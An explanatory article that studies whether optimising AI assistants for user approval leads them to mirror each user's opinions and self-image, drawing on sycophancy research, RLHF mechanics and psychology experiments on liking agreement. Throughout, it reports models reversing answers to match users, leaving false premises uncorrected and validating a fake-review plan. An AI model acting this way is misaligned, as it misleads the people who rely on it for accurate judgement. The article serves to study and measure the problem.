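# Does optimising for user approval turn AI assistants into mirrors of their users?

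## What mirroring is and where user approval enters training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that learn to continue text and that developers then train further to answer questions and follow requests. Part of this training draws on human approval. Developers record which answers people prefer and adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Because people also tend to approve of those who agree with them, the assistant may learn to repeat each user's opinions back to them. Researchers have studied this risk since about 2022, mostly under the name "sycophancy".

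### One question, two users

Suppose two managers ask the same assistant whether remote work makes teams more productive. The first adds that she closed her office two years ago and has never regretted it. The assistant agrees with her, citing fewer interruptions and a wider choice of staff. The second adds that he has just ordered everybody back to their desks because remote teams get less done. The assistant agrees with him too, citing quicker decisions and easier training of new people. Neither answer would look odd to the manager reading it, and only someone who compared the two would notice that the assistant had agreed with opposite views.

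That comparison is the flip test, which means asking the same question with the user's stated view reversed and checking whether the answer reverses too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it on 17 models in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked a model a neutral question about an everyday matter thirty times and kept the topic only if at least 80% of the answers took the same side. Then they opened a new conversation, stated the opposite preference without arguing for it, and asked again. In their illustration, a model that reliably calls cleaning up after pets good calls it bad once the user expresses a dislike of it. Between 5% and 56% of answers reversed, depending on the model.

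The test has the great convenience that nobody needs to know the right answer. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn it into a score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

S = log10 [ P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no) ]

A model that answers yes to 80% of questions when the user leans towards yes, and to 8% when the user leans towards no, scores 1. A model unaffected by the user's leaning scores 0, and a negative score means the model's answers shift away from the user's leaning.

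A reversal can have several causes, though. The crudest is a habit of agreeing, which requires no information about the user beyond the prompt. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented a model with both sides of the same topics. The model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt sounded like a chat between friends, but only 5% of the time with neutral wording and 2% with expert wording, because it then declined to endorse either side.

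To adapt to a particular user, an assistant must infer the person's outlook from a stored profile or earlier conversations. It can then slant its answer towards that outlook even when the question contains no opinion to agree with. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured this behaviour separately from agreement with stated opinions. Agreement tended to rise when the model had any context about the user, while slanting towards the user's political perspective rose only when the model could accurately infer that perspective. Both behaviours produce mirroring, which means giving users different answers because their views or self-image differ, with each answer leaning towards the user who asks. Users can avoid simple agreement by not stating their opinions, but that doesn't work against an assistant that has already guessed them.

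Changing one's mind for good reasons is different from mirroring. If the second manager had attached two years of output figures from his own teams, he would have deserved a different answer. Bhalla and Gligorić make the distinction by whether the user offers new content. They consider it rational for a model to revise its answer because of evidence or a good argument, but see it as giving way to social pressure when the model revises because the user sounds certain.

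The line is hard to apply because a preference is sometimes evidence. If a user dislikes classrooms, that is relevant to whether an evening course would be good for them. Jiang and colleagues count every reversal as sycophancy, but their rates vary by topic, from 39% for education and 32% for both relationships and the workplace to 13% for health and 7% for the environment. They suspect that models keep their verdict on widely shared norms and change it where the user seems entitled to a preference. Their set-up also required every answer to open with a verdict of good or bad, which left little room to say that it depends on the user. Some of the reversals are probably reasonable accommodation, so the headline rates are best read as an upper bound on sycophancy.

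### What an assistant can mirror

Remote work is a matter of opinion, but assistants can mirror more than opinions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorts mirroring by content and gives examples. With factual claims, the mirroring can be quite indirect. If a user asks how vaccines cause autism and the assistant replies that the picture is "complex and still debated", it hasn't explicitly affirmed the false premise, but it has failed to correct it.

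Judging the user's own conduct is different because the user is involved in the situation and the assistant usually hears only their account. In another of their examples, a tenant's daughter has fallen ill because the landlord ignored black mould, and the tenant plans to wreck the landlord's ratings using several fake accounts. A sycophantic assistant sympathises and doesn't question the plan, while a better one sympathises just as much but also explains the difference between an honest review and a campaign of false ones.

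Self-image is the part of mirroring most easily confused with flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include beliefs about oneself that are too low as well as inflated ones. A flatterer would tell a despondent student that the essay is brilliant, whereas a mirroring assistant would agree that it is hopeless. Training on approval could in principle produce either response, depending on what the student likes to hear. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls the assistant's version of flattery a "private mirror" because conversations with an assistant usually have no audience, while human flattery often has one that may wince or laugh.

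Sycophancy also involves tone. In three studies for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three related but distinct groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, while their response to uncritical agreement was ambiguous. An assistant can therefore sound cheerful while disagreeing with the user, and a developer who removes the gushing because users complain about it may be left with an assistant that still agrees with everything, but in a sober tone.

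### When agreement is right

Agreement is not a fault in itself. A user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun should hear that this is correct, and a user who prefers tea should get advice about tea. Agreement is warranted when the claim deserves it on its merits, and unwarranted when the claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Both managers got unwarranted agreement, because the evidence on remote work is mixed and each should have heard the other side.

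The opposite failure is over-correction, where an assistant disputes a user who is right or who holds a legitimate preference. This causes real harm, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention the case of talking someone out of a correct medical decision. A test that only counts agreement would miss this harm, and an assistant that contradicts everyone would get the best score.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) classifies a response as sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, a view of themselves), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction or overstating certainty. Warmth and empathy don't meet the third condition on their own. That condition is the weak point, because somebody has to judge whether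 damage occurred, and people will judge differently on moral or religious questions.

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers use the word sycophancy for many different things. The most useful sense here is agreeing with, validating or praising the user when the facts or good judgement call for something else. Sycophancy and mirroring overlap, but they are not the same. An assistant that praises every poem it receives is sycophantic, but it isn't mirroring its users, because every poet gets the same answer. An assistant that plans a meatless week for a vegetarian and a roast for somebody else is adapting to each of them and does nothing wrong.

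### How approval becomes training

Approval shapes an assistant's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT.

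The first step teaches the model to answer prompts. A raw language model only continues text. When Lambert prompted one to say who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated fragments of web pages. OpenAI's contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers.

In the second step people compare. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors saw between four and nine responses from the model and ranked them. A ranking breaks down into pairwise choices, six for four responses and thirty-six for nine, and such records of which response a person judged better are called preference data. From them the team trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

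P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that people should pick A about 73% of the time.

The third step is optimisation. The model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards responses that score well. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human raters, so Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Optimisation pressure is how hard the process pushes towards high scores. Best-of-N applies this pressure without further training. It draws N responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

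The user's opinions enter this procedure only through the prompt. If the people comparing responses choose the one that agrees with an opinion in the prompt slightly more than half the time, the reward model can learn a general rule that agreement with the prompt scores well. That rule produces opposite answers for the two managers, so a model trained once can mirror both without any record of either. How much optimisation amplifies this small preference is a separate, mathematical question.

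RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes two other parts, imitation of good answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards checkable results, as in mathematics. He says RLHF mainly contributes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. These include preferences about advice and opinion, where no program can check the answer.

### Who judges, and when

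An approval signal is any measure of liking that developers use in training or in product decisions. It can produce mirroring only if the person judging the answers is the user or takes the user's side. A rater who marks answers by their own politics pushes the assistant towards those politics for everybody, which is a slant, the opposite of mirroring.

Paid raters judge replies before a model is released, and those replies usually answer someone else's question. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may misread what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. In other projects, the rater's position is closer to the user's. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used preference dataset, were instructed to choose as if they had written the request themselves.

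Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, ask their own question, see two answers, usually from different models, and vote on them immediately. Because the person voting is also the person who asked, any preference for being agreed with can directly affect the voting data.

Thumbs and emoji reactions also come from users as they read, but few users leave them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's assistant attach to about one message in a thousand. They argue that paid raters misrepresent ordinary users, and they chose the heart partly because it correlated with people still using the assistant in their second week. Optimising for it raised heart reactions by up to 28% and made the tone noticeably more cheerful, though they did not measure agreement with users. OpenAI added thumbs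 data to its rewards in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

When training uses return visits or conversation length, nobody rates the responses. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a companion app whose main commercial goal was the share of users still there after thirty days. The paper's simplest label counted a response as good if the user kept talking afterwards, and best-of-N selection then favoured such responses. These signals may arrive minutes or weeks after the answer, and they are noisy because people come back to an app for many reasons that have little to do with any particular reply.

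AI judges stand in for people during training. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the comparisons for harmlessness. Developers now also give such judges a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, whose wording can reintroduce a reward for user approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded validating the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause this problem, so the example shows that it can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

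User approval can also influence which model a company releases after training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes testing a candidate model on a small number of users and checking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage before deciding whether to release it. A company that keeps the versions people like is selecting for approval, even if no reward model scored it. The same account lists correctness and safety alongside user approval among the training rewards, so approval competes with other pressures.

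### The chain from liking to belief

The claim that optimising for approval turns assistants into mirrors is really five claims in a row:

1. People like agreement, from chatbots as well as from each other.
2. The feedback that developers collect records this liking.
3. Training on the feedback amplifies it.
4. The resulting models adapt their answers to the individual user.
5. Users' beliefs shift as a result.

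Each of these claims could be false even if the ones before it are true. People may enjoy agreement in conversation and still choose the more accurate answer when comparing two side by side. Raters may not share the opinions in the prompts they read, or rewards for correctness may outweigh a slight preference for flattery. The fourth claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to the first three. A language model learns from ordinary text what kinds of people hold what kinds of views, so given a description of its user, it might write to suit that person even if it was never rewarded for doing so. Evidence that an assistant mirrors its users is therefore not enough to show that optimising for approval caused the mirroring.

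## Psychology experiments on why people like those who agree with them

The first claim in the chain is that people like agreement. The American psychologist Donn Byrne tested this idea experimentally in 1961, and hundreds of studies followed. They leave little doubt that people tend to prefer others who share their attitudes, an effect psychologists call similarity-attraction. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. The reason matters for AI assistants because a system that learns to please people would behave differently depending on why agreement pleases them.

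### The bogus stranger

Byrne asked students for their opinions on a list of issues. Later he showed each student a fake questionnaire, filled in to agree or disagree with that student's own answers. He said another student had completed it, and asked how much they thought they would like this person. The students knew almost nothing else about the person, so differences in liking had to come from the amount of agreement.

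A stranger who shares eight of your opinions might share eight out of eight or eight out of sixteen. Byrne and Nelson, in *Attraction as a Linear Function of Proportion of Positive Reinforcements* (1965), varied the number and the proportion separately. Liking rose with the proportion in roughly a straight line, while the number of shared opinions made little difference. Byrne called the relationship the law of attraction, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Donn Byrne* gives his equation:

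Y = 5.44X + 6.62

X is the proportion of shared attitudes and Y is liking on a scale from 2 to 14. A stranger who disagrees about everything gets 6.6 points, one who agrees about half gets 9.3, and one who agrees about everything gets 12.1. Each extra tenth of agreement adds about half a point, including the last. If the same relationship held for assistants, one that already agreed with its user nine times out of ten would still become more likeable by agreeing the tenth time too.

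People in such experiments may like a stranger who agrees with them because the stranger's opinions seem normal, since most participants hold common views themselves. Singh, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *On the Importance of Trust in Interpersonal Attraction from Attitude Similarity*, avoided this problem by choosing twelve issues on which students in Singapore were evenly split, including divorce, the death penalty and the ranking of schools. Ninety students read the answers of a supposed partner for a later project, who agreed with them on none, half or all of the issues. Liking again rose linearly with the share of issues on which they agreed.

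Montoya, Horton and Kirchner pooled 460 results from 313 studies of similarity in personality and attitudes in *Is Actual Similarity Necessary for Attraction?* (2008). Actual similarity correlated with liking at r = .47 and perceived similarity (how alike people thought they were) at r = .39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both correlations are large for social psychology.

However, the link between actual similarity and liking depends heavily on how well the people know each other. It was strongest when participants only read about the other person and weaker once the two had met briefly. In existing relationships it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although perceived similarity still predicted liking. PsyPost's *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think* reports on a later synthesis of research on long-term couples,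 which likewise found only a modest and inconsistent link between similarity and how well relationships turn out.

The effect of actual similarity may fade among friends and couples because they have already dropped most of the people with whom they disagreed badly, leaving less variation to measure. They also have years of other experience to go on. The persistent effect of perceived similarity is hard to interpret because people can also assume that those they like must agree with them. Only experiments that manipulate agreement, as Byrne's did, can show that it causes liking.

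A new user of an assistant is in much the same position as Byrne's students. They know the assistant only through text, and a mirroring assistant bases the opinions in that text on theirs. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for two years may be more like an old friend, and agreement might then count for less. We can't learn from studies of human relationships whether it does, because an assistant that adapts to its user doesn't have to find someone who already agrees with it.

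### What people get out of agreement

Byrne's own explanation was that agreement is rewarding. People want to understand the world correctly but can't check most of their opinions, so they take comfort when somebody else shares them. They then associate that pleasant feeling with the person who agreed. On this account, an assistant's agreement should please users most on questions where they can't look up the answer.

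Another possibility is that people like those who agree with them because they expect to be liked in return. Singh and colleagues describe this expectation as the most important link between agreement and liking in earlier research. Aronson and Worchel (1966) tried to separate the effects of agreement and being liked by having a confederate agree or disagree with a participant and then express either liking or dislike. The participants responded to the liking but not to the agreement. Byrne objected that the confederate hadn't disagreed enough, and when his group widened the gap in opinions, both agreement and liking made a difference. If expected liking fully explained the effect, agreement from a machine should have little appeal to people who are sure that it can't like anybody.

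Agreement can also seem like evidence of good judgement. Someone convinced that the death penalty is wrong will think that a stranger who says so has got an important question right. In *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (2013), Montoya and Horton compared this kind of explanation with Byrne's across 240 laboratory studies by looking at what made the effect stronger or weaker, including how central the attitudes were to the person and how prominent the information was. The pattern largely fitted the view that people use attitudes as information about the other person. In *A Two-Dimensional Model for the Study of Interpersonal Attraction* (2014), Montoya and Horton proposed that people like others whom they judge able and willing to help them.

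This explanation is the most troublesome one for developers who rely on ratings. A rater who thinks agreement is a sign of competence sincerely believes that the agreeing answer is better, so instructing them to reward accuracy won't remove the bias. The instruction might even make the bias worse on contested questions, where raters judge accuracy mainly by their own opinions.

Singh and colleagues argue that explanations of why people like those who agree with them have left out trust. In their experiment with 90 students, the amount of agreement accounted for 46% of the variation in how much participants trusted their partner, but only 17% of the variation in whether they wanted to meet and work with them. Once the analysis took trust into account, agreement had no detectable effect of its own on liking. In further experiments, trust still helped explain liking alongside good mood, respect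 and the expectation of being liked. But participants always answered the questions about trust first, and the experimenters didn't manipulate trust directly, so liking could have produced the trust. The evidence that agreement increases trust is stronger, because the experimenters did manipulate agreement. That effect probably matters more than being liked for an AI assistant, because people may act on its answers.

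Rosenbaum argued in *The Repulsion Hypothesis* (1986) that researchers had misread all the evidence. Nearly all of them had compared how much people liked strangers who shared their attitudes and strangers who didn't. Rosenbaum added a group who learned nothing about the stranger's attitudes. They liked the stranger about as much as people who learned that the stranger agreed with them. Only disagreement had an effect, which was to make people like the stranger less. Byrne's equation can't rule this out because it doesn't predict how much people will like a stranger whose opinions they don't know.

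In their reply, *The Repulsion Hypothesis Revisited* (1989), Smeaton, Byrne and Murnen kept the number of disagreements fixed and added agreements. Liking still rose. They also pointed out that people tend to assume strangers share their views, so a stranger with unknown opinions isn't neutral. Rosenbaum's strong claim that agreement has no effect therefore fails, but disagreement may well weigh more than agreement. Research on politics fits that weaker claim. *Political Opposites Do Not Attract* (Mallinas, Crawford and Cole, 2018) found that participants became more uncomfortable with a person after learning that the person's ideology differed from their own.

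The balance between attraction to agreement and repulsion from disagreement affects what an assistant would learn from approval. If people mainly dislike disagreement, an assistant can avoid most of their disapproval by not taking a side, so training might make it evasive. If they also enjoy agreement, taking the user's side would win more approval than evasion. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment with agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers.

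### Praise or confirmation

When people's opinions are about themselves, rather than about divorce or the death penalty, agreeing with them can fail to please them. Self-enhancement is the tendency to seek favourable feedback about oneself. Self-verification, a theory that the psychologist William Swann developed from the early 1980s, is the tendency to seek feedback that confirms one's existing view of oneself, even an unfavourable one. Swann argues that people rely on a stable picture of themselves to predict how others will treat them, so an unexpected compliment can be unsettling as well as pleasant.

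Both theories predict that people who think well of themselves will like praise, so they differ only for people with negative self-views. In *Why People Self-Verify* (1992), Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler told participants that one evaluator had formed a favourable impression of their personality and another an unfavourable one, then asked which evaluator they would rather meet. People with positive self-views tended to choose the favourable evaluator, while people with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable one. Participants were asked to think aloud as they chose, and those who picked the unfavourable evaluator said, for example, that this person seemed to know them or that the meeting would go more smoothly.

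Choosing a critical evaluator seems to take some thought. In an earlier set of experiments, Swann and others found that people who were rushed or distracted chose the favourable evaluator even if they had a low opinion of themselves. Simply Psychology's *Self-Verification Theory* explains that participants with negative self-views chose the critical evaluator only when they had time to reflect. Liking praise takes one step, whereas self-verification also requires people to compare the praise with what they believe about themselves.

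Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, pooled the studies that could test both motives. They measured self-enhancement by how far participants in general preferred favourable evaluations, and self-verification by how far that preference depended on the person's self-view. The averages, again as correlations, varied with what the researchers had asked people to do:

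| What the studies measured | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements, such as how accurate the feedback is | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings after receiving the feedback | .29 | .13 |
| Which feedback or evaluator people seek | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality when rejection is a real risk | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality when rejection is unlikely | .05 | .19 |

Praise therefore tends to make people feel better even when they don't believe it. Kwang and Swann also conclude that self-verification is the stronger motive in people's judgements and in the feedback they seek, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. For feedback seeking, they give a 95% confidence interval of .016 to .040 for the difference between the two motives. The width of that interval matches a calculation that treats all 1,624 participants as separate estimates of the difference, although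 they came from 19 studies with widely varying results. Treating each study as one estimate gives an interval of about −.09 to .15, which includes zero. The advantage for self-verification in judgements becomes uncertain in the same way. The advantage of praise in feelings remains, as do the opposite results for high and low risk of rejection.

Results for feedback seeking also differed by how it was measured. When people rated how much they would like to see each piece of feedback, self-enhancement was stronger (.41 against .27). When they had to choose which feedback to see, self-verification was stronger (.32 against .18). These averages come from only eight studies of ratings and six of choices, so they are suggestive at best.

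The risk of rejection makes the biggest difference. Rudich and Vallacher (1999) ran two experiments on how people choose between evaluators. In the first, participants had no particular reason to fear rejection, and the self-verification effect was .36. In the second, the critical evaluator also seemed likely to reject them, and the effect reversed to −.62, with people who thought badly of themselves now especially drawn to the favourable evaluator. Kwang and Swann left the second experiment out of their averages because it mixed criticism with rejection, but they sorted studies of couples by the risk of rejection. Among dating couples, where partners can leave easily, praise went with better relationships. In marriages, being seen as one sees oneself mattered more, provided that the criticism concerned specific traits such as intelligence and not whether the person was loving.

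An assistant can't leave its user, so users with low self-views risk little by preferring one that confirms those views. The low-risk results are therefore the better comparison, but still not a close one. A wife who knows that her husband is disorganised and stays with him anyway gives him evidence about their marriage, and an assistant can't give its user equivalent evidence.

Accuracy and favourability can also each make feedback appealing. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (1969), confederates gave every participant four evaluations, one for each combination of favourable or unfavourable and accurate or inaccurate, so the effect of accuracy could be separated from that of praise. Participants liked the favourable evaluators more than the unfavourable ones, and the accurate ones more than the inaccurate ones.

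Kwang and Swann similarly criticise dozens of well-known studies of self-enhancement for not measuring what participants thought of themselves. About 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views, so if most participants prefer praise, they may be enjoying the flattery or may simply think it is accurate. The same problem would affect any experiment that finds users prefer compliments from an assistant without first asking how they see themselves.

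### Agreement with a motive

The strangers in Byrne's experiments had supposedly filled in their questionnaires without knowing who would read them, so they had no reason to please anyone. When someone agrees with their boss, the boss may suspect them of trying to win favour, which psychologists call ingratiation. Gordon's meta-analysis *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996) found that flattery and conforming to another person's opinions both usually made the ingratiator more likeable, though flattery was generally more effective. The benefit shrank when the motive was obvious.

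Gordon also found that the targets of ingratiation judged the ingratiator more favourably than onlookers did. This is a reason to expect different approval signals to produce different results. Paid raters who read someone else's conversation are onlookers, so they may notice flattery that the user enjoyed. Users who vote on answers to their own questions are targets, so other things being equal, their votes should reward ingratiation more, even if they are no less intelligent or careful than the paid raters.

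People also prefer agreement when choosing what to read. In a typical experiment on selective exposure, participants state an opinion and then choose articles from a list of titles, some supporting the opinion and some challenging it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues pooled such studies, with almost 8,000 participants in total, in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009). On average, people preferred the supporting information by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The participants weren't meeting anyone who might like them, so the expectation of being liked can't be the only reason people prefer agreement.

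The preference was weaker when people held their view with little conviction or when the view had little to do with their values. It reversed when the unwelcome information was useful for what they were trying to do. Someone preparing for a debate wants to read the other side's arguments, and a patient deciding on an operation has good reason to read about the risks. Assistants get many requests like these, where the user has a task to finish and a pleasing but wrong answer would hurt them. Byrne measured the liking for agreement in students with nothing at stake, so his results probably overstate how much agreement would influence ratings of such answers.

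### Computers that flatter

Long before language models existed, researchers tested whether flattery works when it comes from a machine. For *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 students play a guessing game with a computer, suggesting questions that would help the program identify animals. One group received praise that they believed reflected the quality of their suggestions. A second group received the same sort of praise but had been told it had nothing to do with what they wrote. The rest got neutral messages without evaluation.

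The students who knew that the praise was empty still felt better than the neutral group, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer. On these measures they responded much like the students who believed the praise. Few of them can have thought that a 1990s guessing game liked them, so praise can evidently work without that belief. However, the experiment was small and tested praise for a trivial task. The result is consistent with self-enhancement, but because Fogg and Nass didn't compare students with high and low self-views, it doesn't rule out self-verification in the majority who thought well of themselves.

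Other experiments tested whether users prefer a computer whose manner matches theirs. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues paired students who had dominant or submissive personalities with a computer that gave the same advice in either confident or tentative language. The students preferred the computer whose style resembled their own. But in *Consistency of Personality in Interactive Characters* (2000), Isbister and Nass found that participants tended to prefer an animated character whose personality complemented theirs. The evidence that people prefer a similar personality is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they prefer similar opinions.

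### Three predictions for assistants

Suppose a woman shows an assistant a short story she wrote. She believes she has no talent, and she mentions that literary prizes have become a popularity contest. Similarity-attraction predicts that she will prefer an assistant that agrees with her about the prizes. Self-enhancement predicts that she will want it to praise her story. If self-verification is stronger, she will prefer it to agree that she has no talent.

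If users' approval reflected only self-enhancement, the desire to be seen favourably, an assistant optimised for it would compliment everyone alike. Similarity-attraction, the tendency to like people who resemble us, and self-verification, the desire to have our view of ourselves confirmed, would both lead it to mirror its users. Depending on which motives shape users' approval, an assistant could mirror their politics while flattering all of them about their work.

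The theories also overlap, because the woman might prefer the harsh verdict just because she likes agreement, without needing to confirm her self-image. To separate the theories, researchers could give her the same verdict on a stranger's story that she rates just as poorly. Self-verification implies that agreement should matter more to her when the story is her own, especially if she is certain that she lacks talent.

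An informative experiment would record people's opinions and self-views before they see any response, and recruit enough people with low self-views to study them separately. It would independently vary whether the assistant praises the user and whether it agrees with their opinions. It would also measure approval in more than one way. If Kwang and Swann's pattern carries over, people should favour praise when they give a thumbs-up on impulse, but confirmation of their self-views should matter more when they consider which assistant to consult again. The quality of the stories would also need to vary, because a writer who prefers a harsh verdict on a bad story may just want to know the truth.

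## Experiments on whether people prefer chatbots that agree with them

Byrne's participants judged strangers who existed only as completed questionnaires, and the flattering computer of the 1990s could do little more than play a guessing game. Language models can defend an opinion at length, so researchers can now test similarity-attraction in conversation. In most of their experiments, people like a chatbot better when it agrees with them, but the preference is weaker than the research on strangers would suggest, and heavy flattery can cancel it.

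### Shared opinions and shared personalities

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) is the closest equivalent to Byrne's experiment. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK, who filled in a personality questionnaire and gave their opinions on one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, spending on space exploration, higher taxes for the rich, animal research, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Each participant then discussed the topic with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. In instructions hidden from participants, the researchers told the model to argue for or against the motion and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. They assigned both at random, so some people talked to a model that shared their opinion and others to one that opposed it.

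Afterwards participants rated the model on five-point scales. Those who shared its opinion found it more trustworthy, competent and warm, and were more satisfied with it. Sharing its personality didn't help. The table shows how many standard deviations a rating rose or fell when the match in opinion or personality improved by one standard deviation:

| Rating | Match in opinion | Match in personality |
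|---|---|---|
| Trust | .22 | −.07 |
| Competence | .19 | −.06 |
| Satisfaction | .16 | −.05 |

These effects of opinion are consistent but modest. Even for trust, the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation between participants, compared with 46% for agreement in Singh and colleagues' experiment in Singapore. Those students knew only their partner's opinions, while the British participants could also judge the model by several minutes of fluent conversation.

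Overall, users were about as satisfied when the model argued for a motion (an average of 3.43) as when it argued against (3.54). Giving the model a fixed opinion wouldn't have raised these ratings much, because it would have gained approval from people on one side and lost it from people on the other. Only a model that took each user's side would have pleased both. This creates an incentive to mirror users, which the experiment isolates better than most research on sycophancy, which tends to compare a chatbot that supports everybody with one that supports nobody.

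The result for personality is odder. Introverts and extroverts rated the extrovert model about equally, but introverts rated the introvert model lower than extroverts did on trust, competence, warmth and satisfaction. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reticent partner. Conversations with the introvert model were a little shorter (5.7 turns against 6.3), but not especially so for introverts, which doesn't support this explanation very well. Eder and colleagues also suggest that people have come to expect outgoing assistants. The finding adds to the doubts that Isbister and Nass raised in 2000 about matching personalities. If approval signals work the same way, they would push an assistant towards each user's opinions but towards the same sociable manner for everybody.

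### Sounding persuasive and changing minds

Participants also rated how persuasive the model was and answered the opinion questions again. They rated it more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved more when it disagreed. On average, people shifted about 0.2 points towards the model's side, and most of that movement came from people who had started on the opposite side.

It makes sense that an argument for something you already believe sounds good but changes your view little. Only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale, so a lack of room to move probably doesn't explain why those who agreed with the model shifted so little. Eder and colleagues think models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them.

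*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they assumed it couldn't change its mind, and were persuaded more. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their existing view, which protects it. When the experimenters told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, they argued more and the AI lost much of its advantage. People may therefore put up less resistance when a chatbot disagrees with them than when a colleague does.

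Part of the difference could also be a statistical artefact. People who give an unusually strong answer to a question tend to give a milder one when asked again. Someone strongly opposed to spending on space would probably move slightly towards the middle even after a chat about gardening. In this experiment, that shift would count as persuasion if the model had argued for the spending, and as resistance if it had argued against it. This effect can't explain why opinions moved towards the model's position overall, but it would exaggerate the gap between agreeing and disagreeing models. A control group that discussed an unrelated topic would have shown by how much.

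The first half of the finding doesn't depend on that problem. It is consistent with people taking agreement as a sign of good judgement, which would bias even raters who are trying to be fair.

### Choosing a chatbot for personal advice

People may want something different from an assistant when the problem is their own than when the topic is quotas or space exploration, which most people don't ask about. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of personal advice with 3,075 participants in the United States. All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, while a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies added a challenging version that questioned users' views and gave counterarguments.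 The neutral version took the most work to build because language models tend to validate users even without instructions, so the team added a second step to remove validating phrases from its replies.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated what kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted more emotional support from people than from an AI (by 0.77 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64). They had no clear preference about which should provide practical information. In the second study, 391 people talked with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support (0.54) and recognition of strengths (0.73), and it left people more certain about what to do (0.39). It provided the kinds of support that people in the first study wanted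 from those close to them, and its users didn't notice any loss of information.

In the fifth study, 500 people described a situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three unlabelled chatbots, in random order. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The order of the conversations and the topic made no detectable difference.

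This design can also help test Rosenbaum's old objection that people's preferences come more from disliking disagreement than from liking agreement. If he were right, the neutral chatbot should have done nearly as well as the sycophantic one and far better than the challenging one. The chi-squared statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that the two less popular chatbots received about 25% and 20% of the choices, both far behind the sycophantic one. So agreement seems to attract people in its own right, at least when they want advice. However, the evidence covers only first choices, so people who picked the sycophantic chatbot may still have preferred the neutral one to the challenging one. Replies with the validation edited out may also have seemed a little cold, in which case some people chose the sycophantic chatbot for its friendliness rather than its agreement.

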